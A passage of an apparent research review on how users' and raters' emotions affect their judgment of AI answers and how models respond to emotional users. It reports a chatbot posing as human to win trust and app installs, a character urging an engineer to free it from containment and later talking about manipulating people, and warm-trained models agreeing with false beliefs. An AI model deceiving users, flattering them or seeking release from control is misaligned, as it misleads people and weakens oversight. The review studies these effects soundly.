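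Few evaluators judge sexual content, so it matters more for AI whether arousal affects decisions unrelated to sex. The evidence is mixed. Crosby (2021) describes an experiment in which both men and women played blackjack more riskily when aroused, and Ariely and Loewenstein mention in a footnote that their aroused students took more risks with hypothetical money. In *Sexual picture processing interferes with decision-making under ambiguity*, people played a card game in which some decks lost money over time. They did worse when sexual pictures came with the losing decks than when the pictures came with the winning ones. The pictures may simply have drawn people toward whichever deck carried them, which would help or hurt depending on the deck. An attractive persona could similarly make users more likely to accept its answers, whether right or wrong.

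Milder romantic cues may have no effect. Psychologists have claimed that a romantic story or photograph can change how people spend or gamble. Shanks and colleagues challenged this in 2015 with a statistical review and eight studies of their own, which gave different results from the originals. Sundie and colleagues answered that such effects depend on context and that the pattern of published p-values shows they are real. The Shanks group's *Reply to Sundie et al* argues that this defense contradicts itself. Because the effect is in dispute, it would be rash to assume that a flirtatious sentence in a chatbot's answer distorts a rater's view of the facts.

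### An AI that people took for a person

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals spend weeks winning a victim's trust by text message before steering them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether an AI could build that trust. Participants texted with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both partners were human, but one was a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The other was a trained member of university staff.

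Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They trusted the AI partner more on a combined score from several questionnaires (*p* = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection, and was not statistically significant for how reliable the partner seemed.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 participants, 46% (about ten) agreed to the AI's request and 18% (about four) agreed to the human's. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but that depends on how many people agreed to both requests. Everyone dealt with both partners, so the informative cases are the people who agreed to one request and refused the other. On an exact test, the *p*-value is 0.03 if all four people who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's. It rises to 0.07 if only three of them did, and to 0.18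 if none did.

The requests also differed. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, they gave different reasons, and some people may have had more use for the productivity app. The human partners chatted as part of their regular jobs, while the AI was attentive all week, and participants sent the AI 70–80% of their messages. The AI may have won trust mainly by being more available, though a real chatbot would have that advantage too.

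The experiment shows that an AI can win people's trust, but it does not test attraction to a partner known to be an AI. The researchers gave each partner a gender opposite to the participant's but kept all conversations platonic, and they did not measure attraction. The app was harmless, so installing it was not a mistake, and the result cannot show that trust made anyone worse at spotting a bad request. A second request that a careful person ought to refuse would have tested that.

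Participants had some evidence that they were talking to a machine. A few became suspicious, usually because their partner knew so much, but nearly all of those few accepted its denials. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It may also be much easier to choose between two partners than to doubt one, especially one you like.

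### Warmth from a known AI

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two linked studies that varied what people believed about their partner. In these studies, 492 students spent 15 minutes exchanging answers to questions with a same-gender partner, as a way of making friends. Either real students or a language model playing fictional students had written the partner's answers in advance. When participants thought the partner was human and the questions were personal, they felt closer to the AI than to the real students, apparently because the AI revealed more about "itself".

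Participants who were told that their partner was an AI felt less of this closeness, but still felt some. They also wrote shorter replies, which suggests that they were less interested in getting to know it. The effect in the scam experiment would probably be smaller if people knew they were talking to an AI, although friendship between students is a poor guide to romance.

People also feel closer to an AI when it is more competent. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), people felt 0.76 points closer to the warmest version of an AI than to the least warm, and 0.41 points closer to the most competent version than to the least competent. Some of a user's affection may therefore be integral, a response to answers that were useful. The affection becomes a problem if it stays the same when the answers get worse.

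A warm tone does not necessarily increase trust. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to decide whether a fictional city should set aside a budget that experts recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. Participants then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. They knew it was an AI. The assistant always made the same arguments, but in half of the conversations it added greetings, praise and emojis, and in half it explained the arguments using the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

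Neither change significantly affected how much people trusted the assistant, emotionally or as a competent adviser. The plain version was the most persuasive. Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive, by about seven points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts (*p* = 0.03). The version with both warmth and personal references was about as persuasive as the plain one.

The assistant's tone had little effect on people's decisions. Among those who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they used, including one whose tone was not meant to charm them. The researchers designed the question to have no right answer, so the results don't show whether those who changed their minds were gullible or sensible.

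These results do not contradict the scam experiment. Yazan and colleagues tested a few friendly phrases in a session that typically lasted 12 minutes, while Gressel and colleagues tested a week of personal conversation with a supposed human. The neutral assistant also scored above the middle of the scale for warmth, which left little room for the friendly one to seem warmer. With about 100 people using each version, the study could have missed a modest effect on trust. It is good evidence that emojis and compliments are not enough to win trust, but we can learn little from it about someone who has talked to the same character every night for a month.

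An attractive appearance might influence people more than a friendly tone does, though perhaps only in how much trust they report. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) cites an earlier review in which more attractive and humanlike agents could gain trust however reliable they were. That trust could lead people to follow bad advice, but the paper also describes an experiment in which people reported more trust in a humanlike agent, while the quality of its advice determined whether they followed it. Most of the 53 studies in the paper's review used still pictures or imagined situations and asked people how much trust they felt, so they mostly measured feelings that may not predict whether people follow an agent's advice.

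### An engineer and a chatbot character

The most detailed account of romantic attachment affecting an evaluator is a personal essay. In January 2023, a software engineer who had studied AI safety for several years described falling in love with a Character.AI character over several days of conversation. The engineer had set the character up as an advanced AI acting as a girlfriend and expected light amusement. Instead, the engineer spent hours discussing identity and free will with the character, and came to enjoy talking with it more than with almost anyone they knew.

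The engineer understood how language models work and had previously dismissed them as glorified autocomplete, but became attached anyway. They soon decided that this knowledge was irrelevant, reasoning that if a human personality is a story that brain cells keep producing, a character running on a computer is no less real.

The character then asked whether it was ethical to keep her confined. People who worry about advanced AI often propose containment, which means preventing a system from acting outside an environment its developers control. The engineer had believed for years that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but now felt guilty about refusing her. They had no access to the model and could not have released it, but they started planning to build a version with a better memory. They also imagined putting the character in charge of a future superintelligent system as a safety measure.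 The engineer later called that idea absurd, and wrote that they might have been unable to resist letting a truly advanced AI out.

That last statement is a prediction about a situation that never arose, like the answers in Ariely and Loewenstein's questionnaire. It is more informative than most such predictions because the engineer had recently been in the relevant emotional state. Before the experience, the engineer had been sure that nothing like it could happen to them, which is the mistake one would expect from research on hot-cold empathy gaps.

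The essay and the engineer's replies to readers also describe how the engineer's judgment of the model's answers changed. At first they checked everything it produced. Once attached, they blamed bad answers on the limits of the software and credited good ones to the character's personality. When an answer made no sense, they generated others until they got one they liked. If three answers in ten were impressive, someone willing to look at up to four would find an impressive one 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴) and might conclude that the model is far more capable than it is.

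The engineer could still pick the most sensible of several answers, so they could tell good ones from bad. But they had stopped counting the bad ones against her, which is closer to leniency than to an inability to judge. They also rated the answers on the site, believing this improved the model. A company that received those ratings would not have known that the rater was in love.

A reader asked the same character trick questions, got answers that no person would seriously give, and accused the engineer of avoiding questions that would expose such failures. Another reader replied that this was not a mistake, because the engineer knew the character was a machine and had wanted the experience of a girlfriend. That is a fair account of what the engineer was doing at the start, but it is less convincing once the engineer was making plans to rebuild her.

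The engineer's attachment ended when they restarted the conversation and the character talked cheerfully about manipulating people. By then the engineer had a theory that they were especially vulnerable to the character's wit and sarcasm. They had also just come out of a relationship and were depressed after a bad year, but warned readers not to make too much of this. The engineer may be mistaken about which of these things mattered, because a sincere explanation can be wrong, as in the experiment with swapped AI answers.

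### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The engineer had once thought Blake Lemoine must have lost his mind. Lemoine was testing LaMDA, a conversational language model, at Google in 2022 and concluded that it was sentient, or able to have feelings and experiences. He published a conversation with it to support his case, and Google fired him.

Lemoine might have concluded that a chatbot was sentient by reasoning from unusual premises, although people often cite him as someone whose feelings for it clouded his judgment. His conclusion surprised most experts, but that alone does not show that emotion distorted it. There is no agreed test for sentience, and someone who thinks that talking convincingly about feelings is good evidence of having them will be impressed by a fluent language model whatever their mood. Lemoine wrote on Twitter that his opinion was based on his religious beliefs.

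Even if attachment to a model makes people much more likely to conclude that it is sentient, most people who reach that conclusion may not be attached. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 testers become attached to a model, and that 10% of them decide it is sentient, compared with 1% of the other 950. About five attached testers and nine or ten unattached ones would then believe it is sentient. Anyone who attributed a tester's belief to attachment, knowing nothing else about the tester, would be wrong more often than not.

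Any affection Lemoine felt could also have followed from his conclusion, since a person who decides that a system can suffer has a reason to care about it. To show that his feelings distorted his judgment, one would need evidence that they came first and changed how he assessed LaMDA, for example by leading him to dismiss failures that he would have counted against another model. The engineer's essay contains some evidence of this kind, but Lemoine's conclusion does not.

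### How much two cases can establish

Case reports can refute claims that something never happens. The engineer's essay shows that understanding language models and fearing advanced AI do not guarantee that a person will stay detached. Lemoine's case shows that a professional tester can come to believe a model is sentient, whatever the reason. A company should not assume that expertise makes its staff immune.

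Neither case shows whether experts are more or less vulnerable than other people. Experts' knowledge may protect them, or they may be more exposed because they spend more time with chatbots and find them more interesting. One reader of the essay thought emotionally immature people were the ones at risk and was confident of being safe. The engineer answered that they would once have said the same. The reader objected, reasonably, that this reply could be made to anyone, including people who really are safe.

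The cases also don't show how common such experiences are. People who talk to a character for a week and feel nothing rarely write about it, and people who are still in love may see no reason to warn others. Several readers described similar attachments, but people who have fallen in love with a chatbot are more likely to read an essay about it.

Causes are just as hard to establish from a single story. The breakup, the depression, the long hours and the flirtatious setup coincided, and any of them might have been enough on its own or made no difference. The habits the engineer described would be easier to study than the feelings. A chatbot company could compare how often users regenerate answers and challenge wrong ones before and after they start addressing a character as a partner.

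## Experiments on how AI models answer emotional users

The engineer and Lemoine were both judging answers to messages they had written themselves, as anyone who talks to a model does. An evaluator's feelings can therefore affect a rating in two ways. A sad user may read an answer differently than a cheerful user would, and she may also get a different answer because she wrote a sadder message. If their ratings differ, nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether mood changed the answers or how the users judged them.

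Crolic and colleagues avoided this problem by showing angry and calm participants the same scripted chatbot. Current chatbots compose a new answer each time, and several teams have measured how much the answer depends on the user's apparent mood.

### Training models to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendlier manner makes a model less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations with people. They told GPT-4o to write as the user's closest friend would and to keep every fact unchanged, according to the instructions in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) five existing models on the warm replies, ranging from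 a small version of Llama to GPT-4o.

The researchers tested each model before and after this training on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions. The warm versions had higher error rates on all four, by 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between tasks and models. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which must describe cases worse than the average.

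The researchers also added to each question a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model or how much was at stake. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

Warm models were also more likely to agree with false beliefs, a form of sycophancy. In the paper's example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees. Warm models' error rates were 11 percentage points higher than the originals' when users stated a wrong answer, and 12.1 points higher when users also expressed an emotion.

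Several control tests suggest that warmth was responsible:

- **General ability:** The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- **Length:** Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
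- **Cold training:** The researchers trained three of the larger models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be brief and unemotional. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.
- **Instructions:** Simply telling three models to be warm had similar effects, but they were smaller and less consistent.

The cold training is the most important of these controls because it used the same conversations. It is a less exact control for GPT-4o because the researchers had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version than for the warm one.

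### The case against blaming warmth

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of training data caused much of the decline. The training conversations were long, varied chats, while the tests consisted mostly of single factual questions. Training on such chats could make a model worse at the tests, whatever the tone of the chats.

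To find out, they trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source. One version of each model learned from the original replies, another from warm rewrites, and a third from replies whose tone suited the subject. The table averages the three models' scores on three tests that both teams used.

| Test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
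|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical exam questions | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Training on the original replies and training on the warm ones each lowered accuracy by about six points on average. The cold training in the first study could not measure this loss separately, because a brief, direct style might make a model more accurate and hide damage from the conversations themselves. Training on the original, unchanged replies removes that possibility.

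However, the new control does not fully explain the earlier results. If the conversations themselves were harmful, cold training should also have caused clear losses, unless directness offset them. Shi and colleagues also used only small models and about ten times as many conversations as the first study. In that study, only the smallest model lost general knowledge, so fine-tuning of any kind may damage small models more easily.

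The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for misconceptions and medicine, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues let the models answer freely. A model that has to pick an option has little room to soften the truth. Both teams could therefore be right about the models they tested. The obvious next step is to train larger models on the unchanged replies and let them answer freely.

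Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that constant warmth can make models less honest. They trained the same three models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. The warm versions kept most of their accuracy, but their scores for honesty under pressure fell by 9 to 23 points. Versions that used warmth only for emotional support scored higher on honesty for all three models, so how developers train for warmth probably matters as much as whether they do. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports that a modified form of training made four models safer even as their answers became warmer, although their scores on a general knowledge test fell modestly.

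### Whether the finding about sad users survives

To test the effect of sadness, Ibrahim and colleagues asked the same pairs of models the same questions with and without a sad sentence. Adding the sentence widened the gap between the paired models from 7.4 to 11.9 points. A general loss of accuracy from training would affect both kinds of question, so it would not by itself explain the increase. Angry and happy sentences did not widen the gap, which suggests that fine-tuning does not simply make models easier to distract with any extra sentence.

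Shi and colleagues tested emotional users by adding sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to 1,664 questions. The original Llama model's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29% when the user sounded sad, partly because it sometimes offered crisis support instead of an answer. The warm version's accuracy fell only from 53% to 48%. This is the opposite of the earlier finding, but it comes from 100 questions and a model trained on similar medical material. The researchers did not give the emotional questions to the models trained on unchanged replies, or combine a sad sentence with a false factual belief, so the earlier finding has been neither refuted nor properly repeated.

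There is better evidence that a user's mood changes the answers of models not specially trained to be warm. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model first judged each post as someone else's story, then replied to it as if the user had written it. Depending on the model, the replies left out 28% to 46% of the criticisms in the first judgments.

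One post was by a juror who had hidden that he knew the defendant and had pushed for a conviction. A model called this highly unethical when judging it as a stranger's story. When it was replying to the juror and had been told he was sad, it called his satisfaction understandable.

Telling the models that the user had been lonely increased the share of missing criticisms by another 12.9 points on average, compared with 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. Mentioning any of these feelings therefore produced most of the effect.

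Claude's answers changed little when its background instructions described the user's mood, but it held back 16 points more criticism when the user mentioned distress in the conversation. A test that only uses background instructions could miss this effect.

Models often avoided taking a position instead of agreeing. When users shared unpopular opinions, GPT-4o was 63 points more likely to switch from disagreeing to taking no position if the user was angry, though it had originally disagreed with fewer than 40 of the 400 posts.

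These posts have no agreed right answer, so a softer reply is not necessarily a mistake. But if a lonely user rates such a reply highly, the reason may be that she received a more pleasant answer than a cheerful user would have, not that she is a lenient judge.

Emotional wording seems to matter less when a question has a definite answer. In *Bidirectional Emotional Influence in Human–LLM Interaction*, Gozzi and Fallucchi added joyful, angry, fearful or flat wording to language tests for five small models. Performance differed by at most 4.5 points and was best with joyful and flat wording.

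### Praise, anger and blame

Evaluators also express feelings about the model itself, especially after a poor answer. In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) asked supervisors in the United States to work with GPT-4o on a public statement about a toy that had made children ill. After the first draft, participants asked for improvements twice. The researchers randomly assigned them to praise the model, express anger, blame it or stay neutral.

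Four people who did not know which group each conversation came from rated how much the drafts improved, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.70 with praise, 3.53 with anger, 3.32 with blame and 2.84 with a neutral tone. Drafts improved significantly more with praise and anger than with a neutral tone, but not with blame. Since both a pleasant and an unpleasant tone helped, the model may have been responding to emphasis more than to kindness. Participants wrote their own requests, so those who praised or scolded may also have asked for more specific changes. The researchers adjusted for the length of the requests but not their content.

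The participants then asked GPT-4o whether the company should warn its customers at the risk of collapse and 200 lost jobs. GPT-4o put less emphasis on the public interest with angry users than with neutral ones (2.65 against 3.36), and less on the company's interests with users who blamed it (1.08 against 1.78). This evidence is weak. The overall differences between groups were not quite statistically significant, and the paper's abstract describes the results differently. GPT-4o also scored the answers, supposedly from 1 to 5, but the reported spread around 1.08 is too large for that scale, so it must have given some scores below 1.

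Finally, participants wrote an email, without AI help, to a subordinate who had forgotten a safety check. Two raters who did not know which group each writer was in scored the emails from 1 to 5. Emails from people who had blamed the model scored higher than emails from those who had praised it, both for hostility (2.08 compared with 1.21) and for disappointment (2.78 compared with 1.61). A rater who has just scolded one model might similarly judge the next answer more harshly, though rating an answer is different from writing to a colleague.

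The experiment compared blame with praise, so blaming may have made people harsher, praising may have made them kinder, or both. Participants expressed these emotions on instruction and may not have felt them. The researchers also excluded 64 of the 200 participants from the analysis of the model's answers because those participants had not followed instructions. This could bias the comparison if some groups found the instructions harder to follow.

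GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the researchers collected their data in July 2025, so the results for its answers may not apply to the models people use in December 2026. The effect on people's emails, however, depends less on which model they scolded.

### Separating the judge from the answer

An experiment could separate the effect of the rater's mood from the effect of the prompt's emotional tone by varying the two independently. Researchers would write 100 factual questions in two versions, one neutral and one with a sad sentence, and save a model's answers to both. They would then put each rater in a neutral or sad mood, chosen at random, and have them check one of the two sets of answers, also chosen at random.

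Suppose the model gets 10 answers wrong with neutral prompts and 16 wrong with sad ones. Suppose also that sadness makes raters more careful, as Park and Daibo's experiment suggests, so sad raters catch 75% of mistakes and neutral raters catch 60%. The table shows how many mistakes the raters would accept.

| Rater's mood | Neutral prompts, 10 mistakes | Sad prompts, 16 mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.0 | 6.4 |
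| Sad | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Both groups of raters see the same answers, so comparing the rows shows how mood affects the raters' judgments. Comparing the columns shows the effect of the answers, because the raters are in the same mood. The researchers should also calculate d′, in case sad raters flag more answers of every kind.

Suppose people write their own prompts and the model answers live. If neutral people write neutral prompts and sad people write sad ones, the experiment covers only the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table. Both groups accept four mistakes, so sadness appears to have no effect, even though it made the model's answers worse and people better at catching mistakes.

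The design can still include live conversations if the researchers assign the tone as well. Half of the people in each mood would mention feeling sad, and half would write neutrally. Comparing these four groups with the four that read saved answers would show whether people judge differently when the conversation is their own. Some participants would probably ignore the instructions, as many did in the experiment by Bernays and colleagues. The researchers could also let people write naturally, then show the saved conversations to a second group in a neutral mood. If that group rated the answers given to sad users lower than those given to neutral users, the answers themselves would probably be worse.

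Saved answers also have a drawback, because raters need to see the sad message to judge whether a sympathetic reply is appropriate, and reading it may sadden the neutral group. The researchers would have to measure mood again during the task.

Existing experiments cover only parts of this design. Bernays and colleagues varied the tone of the prompts and had outside raters judge the results, but did not vary the raters' moods. Gozzi and Fallucchi planned to have students use chatbots trained to sound joyful, angry or fearful, but had not yet run that part.

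Whether both effects matter depends on the evaluator. A paid rater who compares saved answers cannot change them by being sad, so only the effect on her judgment matters. For an Arena voter or a user who clicks thumbs-up, sadness may affect both the answers and the judgment. In Arena, both models receive the same sad prompt, so the voter may choose between two softened answers and never see the blunter one a neutral prompt would have produced.

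## Studies of the mood and strain of data workers and red-teamers

Data workers label, sort or check material for pay, often in short tasks on a website. Researchers have measured mood while data workers looked up facts, read reviews or thought up ideas, but do not appear to have measured both mood and the accuracy of preference labels in the same people.

### Mood during paid online tasks

In *Just the Right Mood for HIT!*, Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon (2020) asked 600 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to show their mood by choosing one of nine pictures. About 74% chose a pleasant mood, such as cheerful or calm, and 23% an unpleasant one, such as irritated or bored. Each worker then did one of four tasks: looking up a store's star rating, judging whether a review was positive or negative, reading distorted letters, or naming the animal in an image. A third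 of the workers used an ordinary web page, and the rest used a chatbot with either a lively or a polite manner.

According to the paper's summary, workers in a pleasant mood produced results of over 20% higher quality. In the conclusion, however, that figure is qualified with "in the best case", which was a task where workers looked up star ratings through a chatbot.

| Chatbot's manner | Correct, pleasant mood | Correct, unpleasant mood | *p* |
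|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 68.2% | 46.3% | 0.031 |
| Polite | 63.3% | 43.1% | 0.033 |

Qiu and colleagues report no significant difference in accuracy between the moods on the other tasks, including judging reviews, the closest of the four to rating AI answers. Workers in an unpleasant mood also did well at looking up ratings when they used the ordinary web page, getting 76.1% right. The researchers suggest that people in a bad mood may dislike having to make conversation. If so, the problem came from working through a chatbot, which most paid raters don't do.

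These comparisons are also shaky. Each group of workers in an unpleasant mood contained only about 11 people, and mood could have affected accuracy in any of 12 combinations of task and interface. Even if mood had no effect, 12 independent tests would produce two or more significant results about 12% of the time.

The evidence that mood affects engagement is stronger. Among workers naming animals with the lively chatbot, those in a pleasant mood scored 5.1 out of 7 on an engagement questionnaire, and those in an unpleasant mood scored 3.8 (*p* = 0.0001). That difference would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 48 comparisons of the two moods on accuracy, engagement, effort and the number of extra questions answered. In an earlier experiment that Qiu and colleagues build on, mood likewise affected how engaged workers felt, through a sense of reward or accomplishment,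 but had no matching effect on their performance. Qiu and colleagues also cite a study in which workers in pleasant moods performed better at finding information, so it is still unclear whether mood affects accuracy.

Workers who feel more engaged don't necessarily work longer. On the review task with the polite chatbot, workers in an unpleasant mood answered an average of 10.8 optional questions, compared with 7.2 for those in a pleasant mood. A company could easily misjudge its raters' labels if it relied on asking them whether they enjoyed the job.

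### Reported moods and induced moods

The workers reported their moods before they saw the task, so the task cannot have caused the bad moods. But the researchers did not control the workers' moods. Someone who slept badly, has a slow internet connection or needs to finish quickly may be both irritable and inaccurate, without the irritation causing the mistakes.

Careless workers could also create a difference between the mood groups. If 60 of the 600 clicked a mood at random, about 27 would end up in each group, because four of the nine options were pleasant and four unpleasant. They would make up 20% of the unpleasant group but only 6% of the larger pleasant group. If they got every lookup wrong and everyone else got 65% right, the pleasant group would average 61% and the unpleasant group 52%, a nine-point gap unrelated to mood. Qiu and colleagues admitted only workers with good approval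 records, which should have kept out some careless people but probably not all.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that their results call for ways to put workers in a pleasant mood before they start. That follows only if the mood caused the better work, and older experiments on creativity give reason for doubt. In *Affect and Creative Performance on Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Morris, Dontcheva and colleagues (2013) found that workers who were made to feel happy before a creative task did better, but workers who simply reported being happy did worse.

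A company that hired only people who said they were happy would therefore have received less creative work, while one that improved workers' moods without selecting for happiness would have received more. People who report being happy may differ from others in ways that affect their work. For example, they may be more likely to give whatever answer they think an employer wants. Asking about mood may also change its influence, as drawing attention to the weather did in Schwarz and Clore's study of life satisfaction. The result for induced mood is better evidence of cause and effect, but a good mood might help people think of ideas and still make them worse at finding errors, as Forgas would expect.

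In her master's thesis, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) designed a system that chooses who should label each item based on annotators' mood, fatigue and past accuracy. The system reduced labeling errors in her tests, but the annotators were simulated. She built in effects of mood and fatigue based on earlier research on human performance, with fatigue lowering performance by 2% in some runs and 4% in others. Because of these built-in effects, a system that took mood and fatigue into account would be expected to choose better annotators. The tests are evidence that such a system could exploit an effect of mood on accuracy, but not that mood affects the accuracy of real annotators.

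### Drift during a long labeling project

Labels can also change gradually over weeks. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the work of three students who labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. After a training round, they worked through seven batches between mid-March and late May.

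The researchers measured agreement with a form of kappa, a statistic that allows for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa between two students labeling tweets fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five labels, chance agreement is 0.2, so the students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at first and about 68% at the end.

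The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4–1.5 labels during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clearest for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues think these two may have started repeating labels without considering each tweet.

Runs also get longer when one label becomes more common, however attentive the annotator is. If tweets arrive in random order and *p* is the share of each label, then:

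average run length ≈ 1 ÷ (1 − sum of *p*²)

In the finished dataset, about 43% of tweets are neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, which gives an average run of 1.6 identical labels. With 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, the average would be about 1.9. The students may have been labeling without paying attention, or they may just have been labeling more tweets neutral.

Labeling speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the students sped up most early on, while agreement was still high. Agreement fell most sharply after they had stopped getting faster.

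The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labeled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labeled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for the 2,148 whose labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy and interpret borderline cases similarly. They also point out that the later batches, which took longest, coincided with tests and assignment deadlines.

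This result may have explanations other than the raters' state, because a kappa of 0.98 is remarkably high for a task with so many ambiguous tweets. Students who labeled the same tweet in the same minute may have been sitting together and discussing it, although they were supposed to work independently. Simultaneous work was also more common in the early batches, when the students were fresh from training. The researchers did not measure mood or tiredness, so they could not separate these explanations.

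Falling agreement doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's judgment got worse, either. Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. If one student's threshold for calling a tweet negative fell and another's rose, they would agree less even if both could still rank the tweets from most to least negative as well as before.

### Harsher votes on unchanged models

A much larger study found drift in judgments of AI itself. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only votes between models with fixed versions, so the same pairs of unchanged models came up repeatedly. Voters could prefer either answer, call a tie or say that both were bad.

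For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among the 14 pairs with at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, and it rose for every pair.

In 2024, voters became harsher but not measurably worse at comparing answers. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, but when voters picked a winner, the rate at which they chose the stronger model stayed at about 66.5%. The researchers identified the stronger model from the votes themselves, so the steady rate means that voters kept agreeing with the general ranking, which may not match accuracy. The rate also fell during 2023, although there were few votes then.

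A change in who was voting does not fully explain the rise. Among 24,508 voters whom the researchers tracked by network address for at least a month, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. People who arrived later were also harsher on their first vote. Chen and colleagues think better models raised everyone's standards. They also checked whether prompts had become harder. The rise remained among easy English prompts, though the data did not include their text.

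Passing moods probably don't explain such a steady trend, since good and bad days should roughly cancel out across so many voters. But the trend could easily be mistaken for an effect of mood. Suppose a company's raters gave lower scores during a stressful December than during a relaxed May. Their standards might have risen over those months for reasons unrelated to stress. To tell the difference, researchers would need to compare raters in different moods during the same weeks, or have raters score the same few answers throughout.

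Chen and colleagues also tested whether seeing a strong model in one comparison made a voter harsher in the next, and found that it did not. Arena chooses the models, so voters' own choice of models cannot explain this result. Irritation at a bad answer could still carry over, even if admiration for a good one does not.

### Expectations about a model

A description of a model can also change how people rate it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six GPT or Claude models. A web page either described the model accurately or presented it as a better or worse one from the same family. Participants then used the model to recreate an image, write a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms.

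Before using the model, people who had been told to expect a better one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who had been told to expect a worse one rated it at 4.79, a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close.

The quality of participants' work depended on which model they actually used, not on what they had been told. Their opinion of the model rose when it met their expectations and when they became more confident in working with it. The quality of their work did not predict whether their opinion rose or fell.

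These last results are less surprising than they sound. Saying that a model exceeded your expectations is almost the same as saying that your opinion of it improved. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated with human ratings at only about 0.30, roughly as well as human raters' scores correlated with each other. Grades that noisy could hide a modest link between good work and an improved opinion of the model.

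The paper is also inconsistent about when participants gave their first ratings. According to the description of the procedure, they gave them before seeing the web page, but in the analysis the ratings are treated as a result of it. If the ratings did come first, the page can't have caused the initial gap, and the later narrowing may be unusually high and low scores moving back toward the average. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance (*p* = 0.0009), so the description of the procedure is probably a mistake.

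If the effect is real, a few lines of marketing can change ratings of a model about as much as the film clips changed trust in a stranger in Dunn and Schweitzer's experiment. The effect should matter most for users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a product they know by name. Arena voters and many paid raters do not know which model wrote an answer, which helps protect their ratings from the model's reputation but not from their own moods.

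### Distressing material

Some data workers have to read text that is upsetting in itself. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-week project in which a small team labeled 11,973 online comments for qualities such as compassion, respect and moral outrage. The seven who gave feedback reported that toxic comments distressed them and reduced the time they were willing to work. They found a mixture of hostile and friendly comments easier to bear. One found the work demoralizing and dreaded starting, while another thought it had done no major or lasting harm.

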